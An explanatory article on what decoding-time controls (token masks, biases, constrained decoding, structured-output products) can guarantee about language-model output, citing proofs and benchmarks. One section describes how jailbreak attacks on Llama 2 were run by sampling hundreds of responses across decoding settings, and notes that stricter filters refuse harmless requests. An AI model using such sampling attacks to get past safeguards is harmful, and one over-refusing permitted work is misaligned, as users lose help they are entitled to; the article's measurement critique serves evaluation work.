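# What controls applied while a language model is writing can guarantee about its output

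## How does a language model produce text, and where can it be controlled?

A large language model is a statistical model that estimates how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Models of this kind underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A separate, much simpler program, called the decoding program, uses these estimates to write a response piece by piece. The people who run the system can therefore intervene during the writing. They can write the opening words themselves, rule out certain words or formats, or check the text before anyone reads it.

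Controls applied while a language model is writing are often said to "guarantee", "enforce" or "prevent" something. Sometimes the claim is accurate because the decoding program makes it true whichever model it works with. In other cases the claim depends on what the model goes on to write, and only measurement can support it. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the model produces text.

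### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and it may include the space in front. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Tokens do not match words one to one. In a help article for developers, OpenAI listed "time" as token 2435 on its own and token 640 with a space before it.

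At each step the model takes in the request and the response so far, and computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The decoding program turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways of picking. In ancestral sampling, the program draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a value of one gives ancestral sampling, values near zero amount to greedy decoding,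 and values above one make the probabilities more even.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on every token before it. A control that changes the third token can therefore change the probabilities of every later token. The program works from left to right, so it normally chooses each token without information about later ones.

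The loop stops when the program picks the end token, which is part of the vocabulary. Because this token is a candidate at every step, a response can end almost immediately. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens.

The other common way to stop is at a length limit, a maximum number of tokens, whether or not the text is finished. OpenAI's *Create completion*, a reference page for an older interface, gives an example with the prompt "Say this is a test" and a limit of seven tokens. The sample response, "This is indeed a test", looks complete, but its stop code is "length", which means that the program cut it off. A system may also stop because the model has written a string that the developer chose as a stop signal, because the text has filled the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), or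 because a safety classifier has intervened. Vendors return a code for the reason, and a developer who ignores it can mistake an incomplete response for a complete one.

Many recent models work through a problem in a written reasoning trace before giving the final answer. The model generates both in the same token loop, but the system keeps them separate. The gpt-oss models put the trace in a channel named "analysis" and the answer in one named "final", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Users may see none of the trace, but it counts toward the same length limit as the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, and OpenAI warns that a response can reach its limit before any visible text appears.

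Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a reasoning trace can be fluent and consistent with itself while having no causal connection to the final answer. A claim about a model's "output" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether "output" means the trace, the answer, or both.

### One step worked by hand

Suppose a user asks whether to open an email attachment from a stranger, and only three tokens have any chance of starting the response. The numbers are invented.

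| First token | Model's own probability | With "Yes" masked | With "No" forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Maybe | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

A token mask is a rule that gives disallowed tokens zero probability, without giving the model any information about why they are disallowed. When "Yes" is set to zero, the probabilities of the other two tokens add up to 0.5, so the program divides each by 0.5 to bring the total back to one. "No" remains one and a half times as likely as "Maybe".

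Forcing is blunter because the program writes "No" whatever probability the model assigned to it, even one in a million. The model then computes the second token from a text that now begins with "No", and it may continue with a warning about strangers or with "problem, go ahead and open it".

A token bias makes a token more or less likely but, unlike a mask, doesn't set its probability to zero. The program adds a number to the token's logit, which multiplies the token's weight by e to the power of that number before the rescaling. A bias of −1 on "Yes" lowers its probability from 0.5 to about 0.27. A bias of −100, the lowest that OpenAI accepts, lowers it to roughly 4 in 10^44. That is too unlikely to ever be seen, but in principle a model could give a token so large a lead that the bias failed to cancel it.

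OpenAI's reference pages say that a bias of −100 "should result in a ban", but its help article has become more cautious. The article once said that this method had "effectively banned" the token for "time". The current version says only that the bias "strongly discourages" the token, and adds that the model can still produce the word by capitalizing it differently or building it from other tokens. The second caveat matters more because it also applies to a perfect mask. Even if a token is blocked completely, the model may still write the word using other tokens or express the same idea in other words.

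### Where a developer can step in

There are six main places to intervene, in roughly the order in which they come into play.

1. The prompt. The developer writes instructions that the model takes in before it produces anything. These shift the probabilities, but only through the model's own response to them: prompts can request a behaviour and cannot guarantee it, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati note in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026).
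2. The forced prefix. The system writes the opening tokens of the response, and the model writes the rest, which is the continuation.
3. The token mask or token bias. The program alters the probabilities at each step. In constrained decoding, a parser works out which tokens could legally come next in some formal language, such as the data format JSON, and the mask removes all the others.
4. Steering of internal activations. Between the incoming text and the logits, the network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, its activations. Steering changes those numbers so as to make an attribute such as toxic language less likely.
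5. Scoring and choosing among candidates. The model writes several responses and the program returns the one with the best score, a method called best-of-N. The program can also discard candidates until one passes a test, though nothing ensures that one ever will.
6. Filtering the finished text. A rule or a classifier examines what the model has written, and the system passes it on, blocks it or replaces it.

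Someone who runs a downloaded model can use all six, but someone who rents a model through a vendor's programming interface can use only what the vendor exposes. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that vendors increasingly withheld next-token probabilities, partly for security, and offered settings such as temperature instead.

Forced prefixes are a more recent case. Anthropic called them prefilling and used to recommend them as a way to "enforce specific formats like JSON or XML", though they were not available when the model wrote an extended reasoning trace. With Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, reasoning is always on, and a request that contains a prefill or forces the model to call an external tool returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anthropic advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt,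 which holds their standing instructions to the model, instead of prefilling. This changes the kind of control they have, because they now ask the model for opening words that the decoding program used to put in place.

### What a guarantee consists of

Ramnauth and colleagues complain that most safeguards come without an account of "what behaviors are provably prevented, under what assumptions, and for how long". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, similarly argue that researchers who test models by attacking them should define what counts as a successful attack, the distribution of requests, and the attacker's resources and information. Taken together, these demands suggest that a guarantee has five parts: the property claimed, the requests it covers, the probability with which it holds, the assumptions behind it, and whether someone is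 trying to defeat it.

In the masked "Yes" example, the property is that the final answer does not begin with that particular token. The claim holds for every request with probability one. It assumes that the developer looked up the right token number and that the program applies the mask at the right step, which for a reasoning model is the first step of the answer, not of the trace. It also holds against a hostile user who cannot switch the mask off, because the mask does not depend on anything in the request.

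The claim that an assistant will not help people write phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick readers into giving up passwords, depends on someone's decision about what counts as help. The evidence will come from a set of test requests, the success rate will be below 100%, and the result will apply to new users only if their requests resemble the tested ones. Hostile users matter a great deal here, because the test set does not represent a person who rewords a request twenty times until one version works. The length of the conversation matters too. Ramnauth and colleagues stress that an assistant can drift over many turns even when each message looks acceptable by itself.

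The mask on "Yes" provides a by-construction guarantee, a claim about outputs that the decoding program enforces for any model. The phishing claim is a behavioural claim. Its truth depends on what the model tends to write, so someone has to measure that tendency. A probabilistic guarantee is a proved bound on how often a failure occurs, valid only under stated assumptions. For example, a proof might show that a filter lets through at most one harmful response in a hundred, provided that future requests come from the same source as those used to tune it.

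### Attack success, guard models and over-refusal

Claims about how safely a model behaves often rest on an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge classifies the model's answer as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. An attack can send the request unchanged, disguise it, or add an instruction to begin the answer with a phrase of agreement.

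The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues explain, the figure counts the harmful goals an attacker achieved, and an attacker may get many tries at each goal. If a request draws a harmful response one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

A published comparison covered two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta. One attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. Its reported success rate was 89%. The other attack sampled only one response per request, and its reported rate was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates measure different things and cannot be used to tell which attack is better. Similarly, a defence may show a low attack success rate because the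 tester sampled only one response per request.

A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, that labels requests or responses as harmful or not. Meta's Llama Guard is one example, and OpenAI's Moderation API offers a similar check as a service. Both sort text into categories such as self-harm or hate speech, and the surrounding system can block whatever they flag. Ramnauth and colleagues note that such classifiers are limited to the categories and labelled examples their makers gave them, so they can miss subtle harms or harms in other languages. A refusal triggered by a guard model comes from the system around the main model, so it is little evidence of what the main model would have written.

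Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Stricter filters usually cause more of it, and a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal can also affect billing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company resumed charging on September 24, 2026 for refusals that arrive before any output, but only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. Such refusals remain free in the other categories.

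## Which properties of an output hold whatever the model does?

A claim about a model's output holds by construction if it would be true whatever probabilities the model assigned. The test for this keeps the decoding program, its settings and the vocabulary fixed, and lets an opponent who has read the program's code set the probability of every token at every step. If the opponent cannot make the claim false, the decoding program alone makes it true.

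Picturing the model as an opponent is safer than picturing it as a random number generator, because random tokens would almost never form a phishing email even if the program allows one.

A prompt can affect the output only by changing the probabilities, so a claim that holds whatever the probabilities are also holds for every prompt, including a hostile user's. It also holds for a new version of the model if the vocabulary stays the same. OpenAI warns that token numbers depend on the model, so a rule written for one vocabulary may block the wrong token in another.

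In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code that sends requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. From each service's published specification, they built a mask that blocks any address, request method or argument the service does not accept. Errors of these kinds fell to zero, as they would for any model. Correctness also rose, on average by 209% or 143% over the unconstrained models, depending on how much of the request the prompt supplied. The mask does not guarantee this improvement, because a model could still always write a legal request unrelated to the task.

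### Forced tokens, length limits and stop sequences

Forced tokens appear in the output whatever the model does, because the program ignores the model's probabilities when it writes them. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a debugging option that makes it emit a fixed sequence of tokens "instead of sampling randomly". It still computes the model's probabilities for those tokens but doesn't use them to choose the output. The guarantee covers only the fixed sequence, and any tokens after it depend on the model.

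A fixed mask limits the response to a list of tokens. If the list holds only "Yes" and "No", no model can write anything else, but a model could still write "YesNoNoYes". Adding a length limit of one token guarantees exactly one "Yes" or "No", though the model still determines which. That format is enough for a program that sorts emails into two groups.

A maximum length in tokens can be enforced on any model, but the model can use all the allowed tokens on its reasoning trace and return an empty answer. A minimum length can also be enforced. vLLM does this by making the end token unavailable until the response reaches the minimum, but the model can reach it by writing a row of spaces.

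Stop sequences apply to text, however the model divides it into tokens. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, the developer sets "world" as the stop sequence, the model is prompted to write "Hello world", and the program returns "Hello". Whatever the model does, the returned text will not contain the exact string "world", though it may contain "World", and it will be empty if the model writes "world" first. This guarantee depends on the settings, since vLLM lets the developer include the stop string in the returned text. It also depends on the model. According to OpenAI's reference page, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini do not support stop sequences.

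### Banning a token, a word or an idea

Suppose a developer wants a story without the word "blue". A bias of −100 on the token for "blue" can't guarantee this, because a model could score that token more than 100 above every other token. Masking the token works whatever the model does, but it guarantees only that this one token will not appear.

The tokens for "blue", " blue" with a leading space, and "Blue" may all be different. If the developer masks each of them, the opponent can still build the word from pieces, such as "bl" followed by "ue". There are eight ways to divide a four-letter word into consecutive pieces and 16 combinations of upper- and lowercase letters, which makes 128 token sequences if the vocabulary contains all the pieces.

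Masking the pieces as well would interfere with other words. OpenAI warns that biasing a token can affect every word that contains it, so banning "bl" might also remove "black" or "blanket". vLLM's "bad words" option is narrower. It blocks the last token of a sequence only when that token would complete the sequence, so it would block "ue" after "bl" but allow it elsewhere. However, the rule covers a particular token sequence for the word, and the opponent can look for another sequence that spells the same thing.

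A developer can ban the word "blue" by requiring that the text never contain that string, in capitals or not, however the tokens divide it. A program can check this, so the developer can enforce the rule on any model. A model trying to get around the rule can still write "b-l-u-e", "azul", "navy" or "like a cloudless sky".

OpenAI's examples show that a model can easily express an idea without using a discouraged word. If "pot" is discouraged, a soup recipe may call for a "saucepan" instead. In an earlier version of the help page, OpenAI discouraged "time" and asked GPT-3.5 to continue "Once upon a". OpenAI reported that the model continued with "midnight dreary", a phrase from the opening of Poe's "The Raven" that still names a time.

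A mask cannot ban an idea, because a mask can only enforce rules that a program can check on the text, and there is no complete list of ways to express an idea. A classifier can label passages that are about something blue, but its labels can be wrong, so a guarantee about the labels does not guarantee that the idea is absent.

### The constrained decoding loop

Banning even a single word, such as "blue", requires a mask that changes as the text grows, because "ue" is harmless after "val" but not after "bl". Data formats also need a changing mask, since a closing bracket is legal only at some points. Constrained decoding therefore computes a new mask at every step. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025) describes this loop.

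1. Update the parser. The parser reads the newest token and records where the text now stands, for example inside two open brackets.
2. Compute the mask. For every token in the vocabulary, a checker decides whether the text would still have a valid ending if that token came next.
3. Rescale. The program runs the model, applies the mask and rescales the remaining probabilities.
4. Sample. The program picks a token by its usual method.
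5. Append or stop. If the token is the end token, the program returns the text. Otherwise it adds the token and goes back to the first step.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a small grammar for sums such as `1`, `1+2` and `(1+2)+3`. The grammar is context-free, meaning that its rules can nest, like brackets inside brackets. In a simplified version with six ordinary tokens (`1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(` and `)`), the masks look like this.

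| Text so far | Ordinary tokens allowed | End token allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `1`, `2`, `12`, `(` | No |
| `1` | `1`, `2`, `12`, `+` | Yes |
| `1+` | `1`, `2`, `12`, `(` | No |
| `(1` | `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `)` | No |
| `(1)` | `+` | Yes |

Real vocabularies make the second step much harder. A parser works with units called terminals, such as a number or the word "true". As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a model's token may contain several terminals or only a fragment of one. Bhat and colleagues give the examples `}]`, which contains two terminals, and `tru`, which is part of one. Testing tens of thousands of tokens from scratch would take seconds at every step, so practical engines do much of the testing in advance. Many of their errors come from these shortcuts.

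### Why every finished output is valid

Let L be the set of texts that satisfy the constraint, such as all the sums in the example. A text is completable if it is in L or can be continued into a text in L. The proof needs three conditions.

- The parser is correct. Its record always matches the text so far, and it permits the end token only when the text is already in L.
- Every text that the program keeps is completable. L has at least one member, so the empty text is completable, and the mask allows an ordinary token only if the longer text is completable too.
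- The program picks only tokens that the mask allows, whatever their probabilities.

Before the first step, the response is empty and therefore completable. Suppose the response is completable after some number of tokens. If the program picks another ordinary token, the longer response is also completable, by the second and third conditions. By induction, the response is completable after every step. If the program picks the end token, the response is already in L, by the first and third conditions. The loop finishes only with the end token, so every finished output is in L.

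The proof makes no use of the size of any probability, so its result holds for the opponent's model as well.

The check on the end token prevents the program from returning an invalid text as finished. As long as the mask is no stricter than necessary, completability prevents dead ends, where no token is legal and rescaling would divide by zero. The third condition is easy to break by accident. Many systems use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens. If the program does this before applying the mask, the opponent can fill all k places with illegal tokens, leaving nothing to pick.

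### Soundness and completeness

A mask can be too loose or too strict. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines two corresponding properties, soundness and completeness, for a monitor, which is a function that judges whether a text is completable. A monitor is sound if every text it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable text. The paper applies the same terms to the whole decoding procedure, which is sound if every output it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if every output that satisfies the constraint has a nonzero probability of being returned.

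Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a program that could write only `1` would be sound for the grammar of sums. Completeness rules out such programs, which matters to users because an overly strict mask can make the right answer impossible to write.

Nagy and colleagues check the finished text once more before returning it, so their procedure is sound whenever this last check is, even if the monitor is not. The extra check is useful for constraints that go beyond grammar. In one of their examples, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the monitor rejects `+`, which would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but accepts another `2`, because the text could still become `1+221`.

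They also constrain models to obey the type rules of a subset of the programming language TypeScript, which stop programs from treating a piece of text as a number, for example. No monitor for this problem can be both sound and complete, and theirs is only complete, so the procedure may begin a text that cannot be completed into a valid program, discard it and try another. It may return nothing, but it will not return a program that breaks the rules.

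The whole procedure often cannot be complete, since greedy decoding, for example, returns only one output. Nagy and colleagues prove a weaker result for top-k sampling and for top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability passes a threshold p. If the monitor is complete, the constraint never makes a valid output less likely, though it can change how likely valid outputs are relative to one another.

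Proofs on paper can contain mistakes, and so can the programs based on them. Bhat and colleagues verified an algorithm called GreatGramma in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that after any completable text it allows exactly those tokens that keep the text completable, and it allows the end token exactly when the text is in the language being enforced. While doing so, they found a bug in the published construction, which could accept the end token in the middle of an unfinished terminal. An error of this kind could let a response end at `tru` before completing `true`.

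The proof assumes that each individual character is also a token, that no token stands for empty text, and that whitespace can go between any two terminals without changing how the text parses. Python and the data format YAML may not meet the last assumption, because whitespace affects their structure. The proof does not apply to other engines, which run different code. Bhat and colleagues report that earlier work found some optimized algorithms that let invalid outputs through and others that masked legal tokens. An engine may also accept a schema without enforcing all of it.

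### A valid beginning may never end

The induction covers only responses that finish, and the model never has to pick the end token. In the grammar of sums, a model that always picks `1` writes `1111` and so on forever. A model that always picks `(` also obeys the mask at every step, but each one needs a closing bracket, so the text gets further from being valid as it grows. When the length limit cuts it off, the program returns a row of open brackets.

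Ordinary constrained decoding therefore guarantees valid output only when generation finishes, so a developer who relies on it has to check the stop code.

*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 earlier methods and found that eight, including the engines Guidance, Outlines and XGrammar, do not account for how many tokens are left. Raising the token limit does not necessarily help because, as the paper explains, a mask based only on the current text does nothing to make the model stop opening new structures and start closing old ones.

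The mask can ensure that the text is valid before the tokens run out if it accounts for how many are left. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) defines the need of an unfinished text as the smallest number of further tokens that would make it valid. The budget mask allows a token only if one plus the need that remains after it is no more than the number of tokens left. For example, suppose the text is `(1+` and three tokens are left. Picking `1` uses two tokens, one for itself and one for the closing bracket, so the mask allows it. Picking `(` would require at least four, because a number and two closing brackets must follow, so the mask removes it.

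If at least one valid output fits the budget at the start, every output decoded "by any model and sampling rule" is valid, even if it uses the last token in the budget. The theorem also shows that the budget mask is as loose as a mask with this guarantee can be, because any mask that allows even one more token would let some model produce an invalid output. On the schemas in the paper, the budget added no restrictions until the last 17 to 38 tokens. If no valid output fits, the program can report this before decoding starts.

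*TruncProof* (2026) applies a similar mask to LL(1) grammars, a restricted class that is easier to parse. Collura and colleagues' method handles all context-free grammars and keeps several candidate texts at once. They prove that every output it returns is valid, and that it returns at least one if its estimate of the shortest valid output fits the limit. The method considers tokens proposed by the grammar as well as those the model ranks highest, so it can continue even if the model ranks every legal token low.

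These results apply from the point where the constrained text begins. By then, a reasoning model may have used most of a shared token limit, leaving too few tokens for any valid answer. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for the reasoning trace, as vLLM allows.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. The loop above does not describe them, because they have no single "next token".

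*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) treats the unfinished output as fixed pieces of text with holes between them. One of its examples is the C++ fragment `int □() { □2; }`, where the squares are holes that can be filled to give `int main() { return 2; }`. When the model proposes a change, the program checks whether the remaining holes can still be filled to give valid code, and rejects the change if they can't. The induction works as before, with "completable" now meaning that the holes have a valid filling.

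The guarantee of a valid result holds only "up to sampling timeouts", because an opponent can keep proposing illegal changes until time runs out. The check also assumes that a hole can take text of any length, but a real model may have only a few positions left there, which brings back the budget problem.

Many diffusion models fill several positions at once, and separate masks for each position cannot guarantee that the combination is valid. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a decimal point is allowed in either position, but a program that chooses each character independently may write `..`.

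Their program instead draws the whole sequence together, using the model's probabilities restricted to sequences that a finite automaton accepts. Every draw therefore satisfies the constraint, without any rejected attempts. However, a finite automaton is a checker with a fixed number of states, so it cannot follow brackets nested to unlimited depth. The program keeps some positions from each draw and redraws the rest in the next round. Because the kept positions come from a valid sequence, they always have a valid completion of the right length.

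With greedy decoding, this method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% on a test of function calls, in which a model must write a correct request to another program. All of the constrained outputs had a valid format, but 28.5% were still wrong.

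## Do structured-output products deliver the format they promise?

Several vendors sell constrained decoding under the name "structured outputs". The developer sends a schema with each request, and the vendor promises a response that fits it. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and types the data must have, and most products expect it in JSON Schema. For invoices, a schema might require a text field `customer` and a numeric field `total`, and forbid all other fields. The response `{"customer": "Ana", "total": 500}` fits. If `total` were `"five hundred"`, the response would still be valid JSON, but it would break the schema, and an accounting program that reads it might crash.

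The soundness proof for constrained decoding covers only finished responses and assumes that the mask enforces the intended rules. In products, however, a response may stop early, the vendor may return a refusal instead, or the mask may enforce looser rules than those in the developer's schema.

### OpenAI's 93% and 100%

OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in August 2024. The company already had a JSON mode, which aims to produce valid JSON but not to match a particular schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes two further steps. OpenAI first trained a new version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, and this model scored 93% on the company's own benchmark, compared with below 40% for an older GPT-4 model. OpenAI then added a token mask computed from the schema, which raised the score to 100%.

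At 93%, a developer who sends a thousand such requests a day gets about 70 broken responses. The 93% comes from one model on one set of schemas, and harder schemas could lower it. The mask works the same way on harder schemas and with worse models, which is a reason to expect 100% there too. The perfect score alone would not justify that expectation, because the test could have missed rare failures.

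OpenAI began the announcement by saying that outputs "will exactly match" the schemas developers provide. Near the end, it listed the conditions.

- The schema must stay within a subset of JSON Schema.
- The model must not refuse the request.
- The response must not reach the token limit or another stop condition before it is complete.
- The developer must switch off parallel function calls, in which the model makes several calls at once, because these may not match their schemas.

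OpenAI also gave a more careful version of the promise, which is close to what the proof supports. If the model has not refused and nothing has interrupted the response, it "will reliably produce valid JSON matching the supplied schema".

OpenAI deliberately exempts refusals from the schema and returns them in a separate field, where the developer's program can detect them. If a mask enforced the invoice schema from the first token, the first visible character would have to be an opening bracket, and the model could not reply "I'm sorry".

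### OpenAI's current guide

OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its current guide, *Structured outputs*, than the careful one it made in 2024. It says the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema" and lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits. Later in the guide, it acknowledges that the response may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches the token limit.

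A response can be unfinished even when its stop code looks normal. According to comments in OpenAI's sample code for JSON mode, the stop code "stop" means either that the model finished or that it wrote a stop sequence chosen by the developer. If the developer of the invoice program had set "total" as a stop sequence, the response would end at `{"customer": "Ana", "`, which is not valid JSON, and the stop code would still be "stop".

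A response can also keep going without producing anything useful. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, a model that isn't instructed to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON permits whitespace between its elements, so a mask that enforces the format doesn't prevent this. The developer Simon Willison quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who described failures in JSON mode and Structured Outputs as "rarer but more catastrophic", because the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

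The guide also sets out which schemas OpenAI accepts. Every field must be required, but a developer can imitate an optional field by allowing its value to be null. Objects cannot have fields that the schema does not name, and a schema can have at most 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. Schemas can restrict number ranges, text patterns and list lengths, except with fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on their own data. A strict-mode request with an unsupported schema returns an error. OpenAI's separate guide to function calling should show whether the 2024 restriction on parallel calls still applies.

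### "Always valid", in most cases

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* begins with similar promises about Claude: responses are "Always valid", field types and required fields are guaranteed, and developers need no retries for schema violations. Much further down, Anthropic says the feature guarantees compliance "in most cases" and describes three exceptions.

Claude may refuse a request, and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. The response has the stop reason "refusal" but an HTTP status code of 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code will treat the refusal as data. Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. OpenAI recommended such a field in 2024 as a way to improve answers, so a developer who reuses an OpenAI schema with Claude could get refusals.

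A response that reaches the token limit may also be incomplete, and Anthropic tells developers to retry with a higher limit. This doesn't strictly contradict the promise about retries, which concerns schema violations, but a developer who reads only the first part of the page might not write any code for retrying.

The exception for capitalization is harder to notice because it produces no error and the stop reason is the normal one. A schema can restrict a field to a fixed list of values, called an enum. Claude may return a listed value with different capitalization, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the output contains "Conversation Topic 3". The same can happen with fields that allow only one fixed value, and in calls to external tools.

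A mask that enforced the list exactly would block the capital T, so whatever Anthropic enforces is looser than the schema. The difference could cause serious errors in a program that uses the output. Suppose a company sorts its customers' messages by label, with "Billing question" as one of the labels. If Claude returns "Billing Question", a program that compares the two exactly will find no match, and the message may never reach the billing team. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare values, and to avoid lists in which two values differ only in capitalization.

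Anthropic discloses all three exceptions on the same page as the promises and explains how to handle each one, so a developer who reads the whole page has the necessary information. But the phrase "always valid" is shorter and easier to repeat than the exceptions.

The promise also covers only part of what the model writes. Anthropic applies the grammar to Claude's direct output but not to its reasoning trace. Calls to external tools have a separate strict setting. A company that stores reasoning traces therefore can't assume that they follow its schema.

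Besides applying the mask, Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format to Claude. The prompt may well help Claude choose sensible tokens from those the mask allows, but any benefit depends on the model.

### Rules that never reach the mask

Anthropic's grammar cannot express some JSON Schema rules, including number ranges, text lengths and recursive schemas, in which an object can contain other objects of the same kind. Unsupported rules are handled differently depending on how the developer sends them.

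Suppose a developer's schema for a wholesale order requires `quantity` to be at least 100. If the developer sends this schema directly to Anthropic's API, the request fails with an error and Claude writes nothing.

Anthropic also publishes helper functions that prepare requests in various programming languages, and most of them rewrite the schema to avoid this error. In Python, the recommended helper removes the minimum, adds a note about it to the field's description, and sends the simpler schema. It then checks the response against the original schema. Claude can still write a quantity of 5, but the check will catch it, and the developer must then decide how to handle it, for example by retrying.

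One TypeScript helper, `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()`, rewrites the schema in the same way but does not check the response, so a quantity of 5 reaches the order system. The minimum is now only a request in the prompt, which Claude may not follow. Anthropic documents this too, but the developer's own schema still contains the minimum, and nothing in the response shows that the mask did not enforce it.

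SubQ, another model provider, is more cautious. In *Structured outputs*, it tells developers to check for errors, refusals and truncation before they read the JSON, and then to validate it in their own application. This is sensible advice for users of OpenAI and Anthropic too. A validator, a small program that compares finished JSON with a schema, would have caught both the quantity of 5 and the capital T.

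### Ten thousand real schemas

Vendors' pages can show what a product is supposed to do, but testing is needed to find out how often it works. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 10,000 schemas that people wrote for real purposes. Many came from public code on GitHub. Others described functions, web services, The Washington Post's articles, or settings for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many computers. The paper tested four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar) and the hosted products for OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini.

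The tests of the open-source engines used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. For each schema, the prompt contained a simple instruction and two worked examples. The model wrote one response by greedy decoding, and a validator checked it. An engine had 40 seconds to prepare the schema and another 40 to generate the text, and running over either limit counted as a failure.

Geng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a system processes without rejecting them or crashing. Empirical coverage is the share for which it produced a valid response in the experiment. True coverage is the share for which its rules allow every valid response and block every invalid one. A guarantee requires true coverage, but no experiment can measure it directly, because a schema may have infinitely many possible responses.

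The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how often a system returns a valid response once it has accepted the schema.

The differences are largest on difficult schemas. The GitHub Hard set contains 1,240 schemas with 100 to 500 fields each. Gemini is missing from the results for this set because it supported under 1% of the schemas.

| System | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
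|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a mask | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| XGrammar | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Llamacpp | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Guidance | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Outlines | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

OpenAI's product has a perfect compliance rate, while Guidance fails almost a third of the time by that measure. But Guidance has higher empirical coverage, with valid responses for about 510 of the schemas compared with about 110 for OpenAI's product. Coverage matters more to a developer who is still choosing a product and has a complicated schema, because OpenAI would probably reject it. A developer whose schema OpenAI has already accepted can mostly ignore the rejections and compare compliance rates.

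The comparison is a little unfair in both directions, because OpenAI's product ran on a much more capable model and the accepted schemas were probably easier than average.

Compliance was much higher on easy schemas. On a set of 1,707 function descriptions, every system had a compliance rate of at least 0.93, and Llama without a mask reached 0.90. A developer who needs only a few simple fields may never see a failure.

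OpenAI's compliance rate was 0.97 on GitHub Easy and 0.92 on GitHub Medium, or roughly 15 to 20 failures in each set among the schemas that OpenAI had accepted. Acceptance of a schema therefore did not guarantee valid output. The failures do not prove that OpenAI's masks were faulty, because a refusal, a truncated response or a timeout could also have caused them.

Outlines had a compliance rate of 0.06 on GitHub Hard. Geng and colleagues attribute its low rates mainly to timeouts during generation, and found that some common rules, such as limits on the length of a list, often took Outlines between 40 seconds and ten minutes. A response that slow is useless in a live chat but might be acceptable for a job that runs overnight. The timeouts are not evidence that the mask lets invalid text through, and the 0.06 rate does not mean that 94% of finished responses broke the schema.

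The products have also changed since then. According to the researchers' feature list, OpenAI's product did not support text patterns, number ranges or list lengths, but its current guide includes all three. The old coverage figures are therefore a poor estimate of what OpenAI accepts today.

### Rejecting a schema or loosening it

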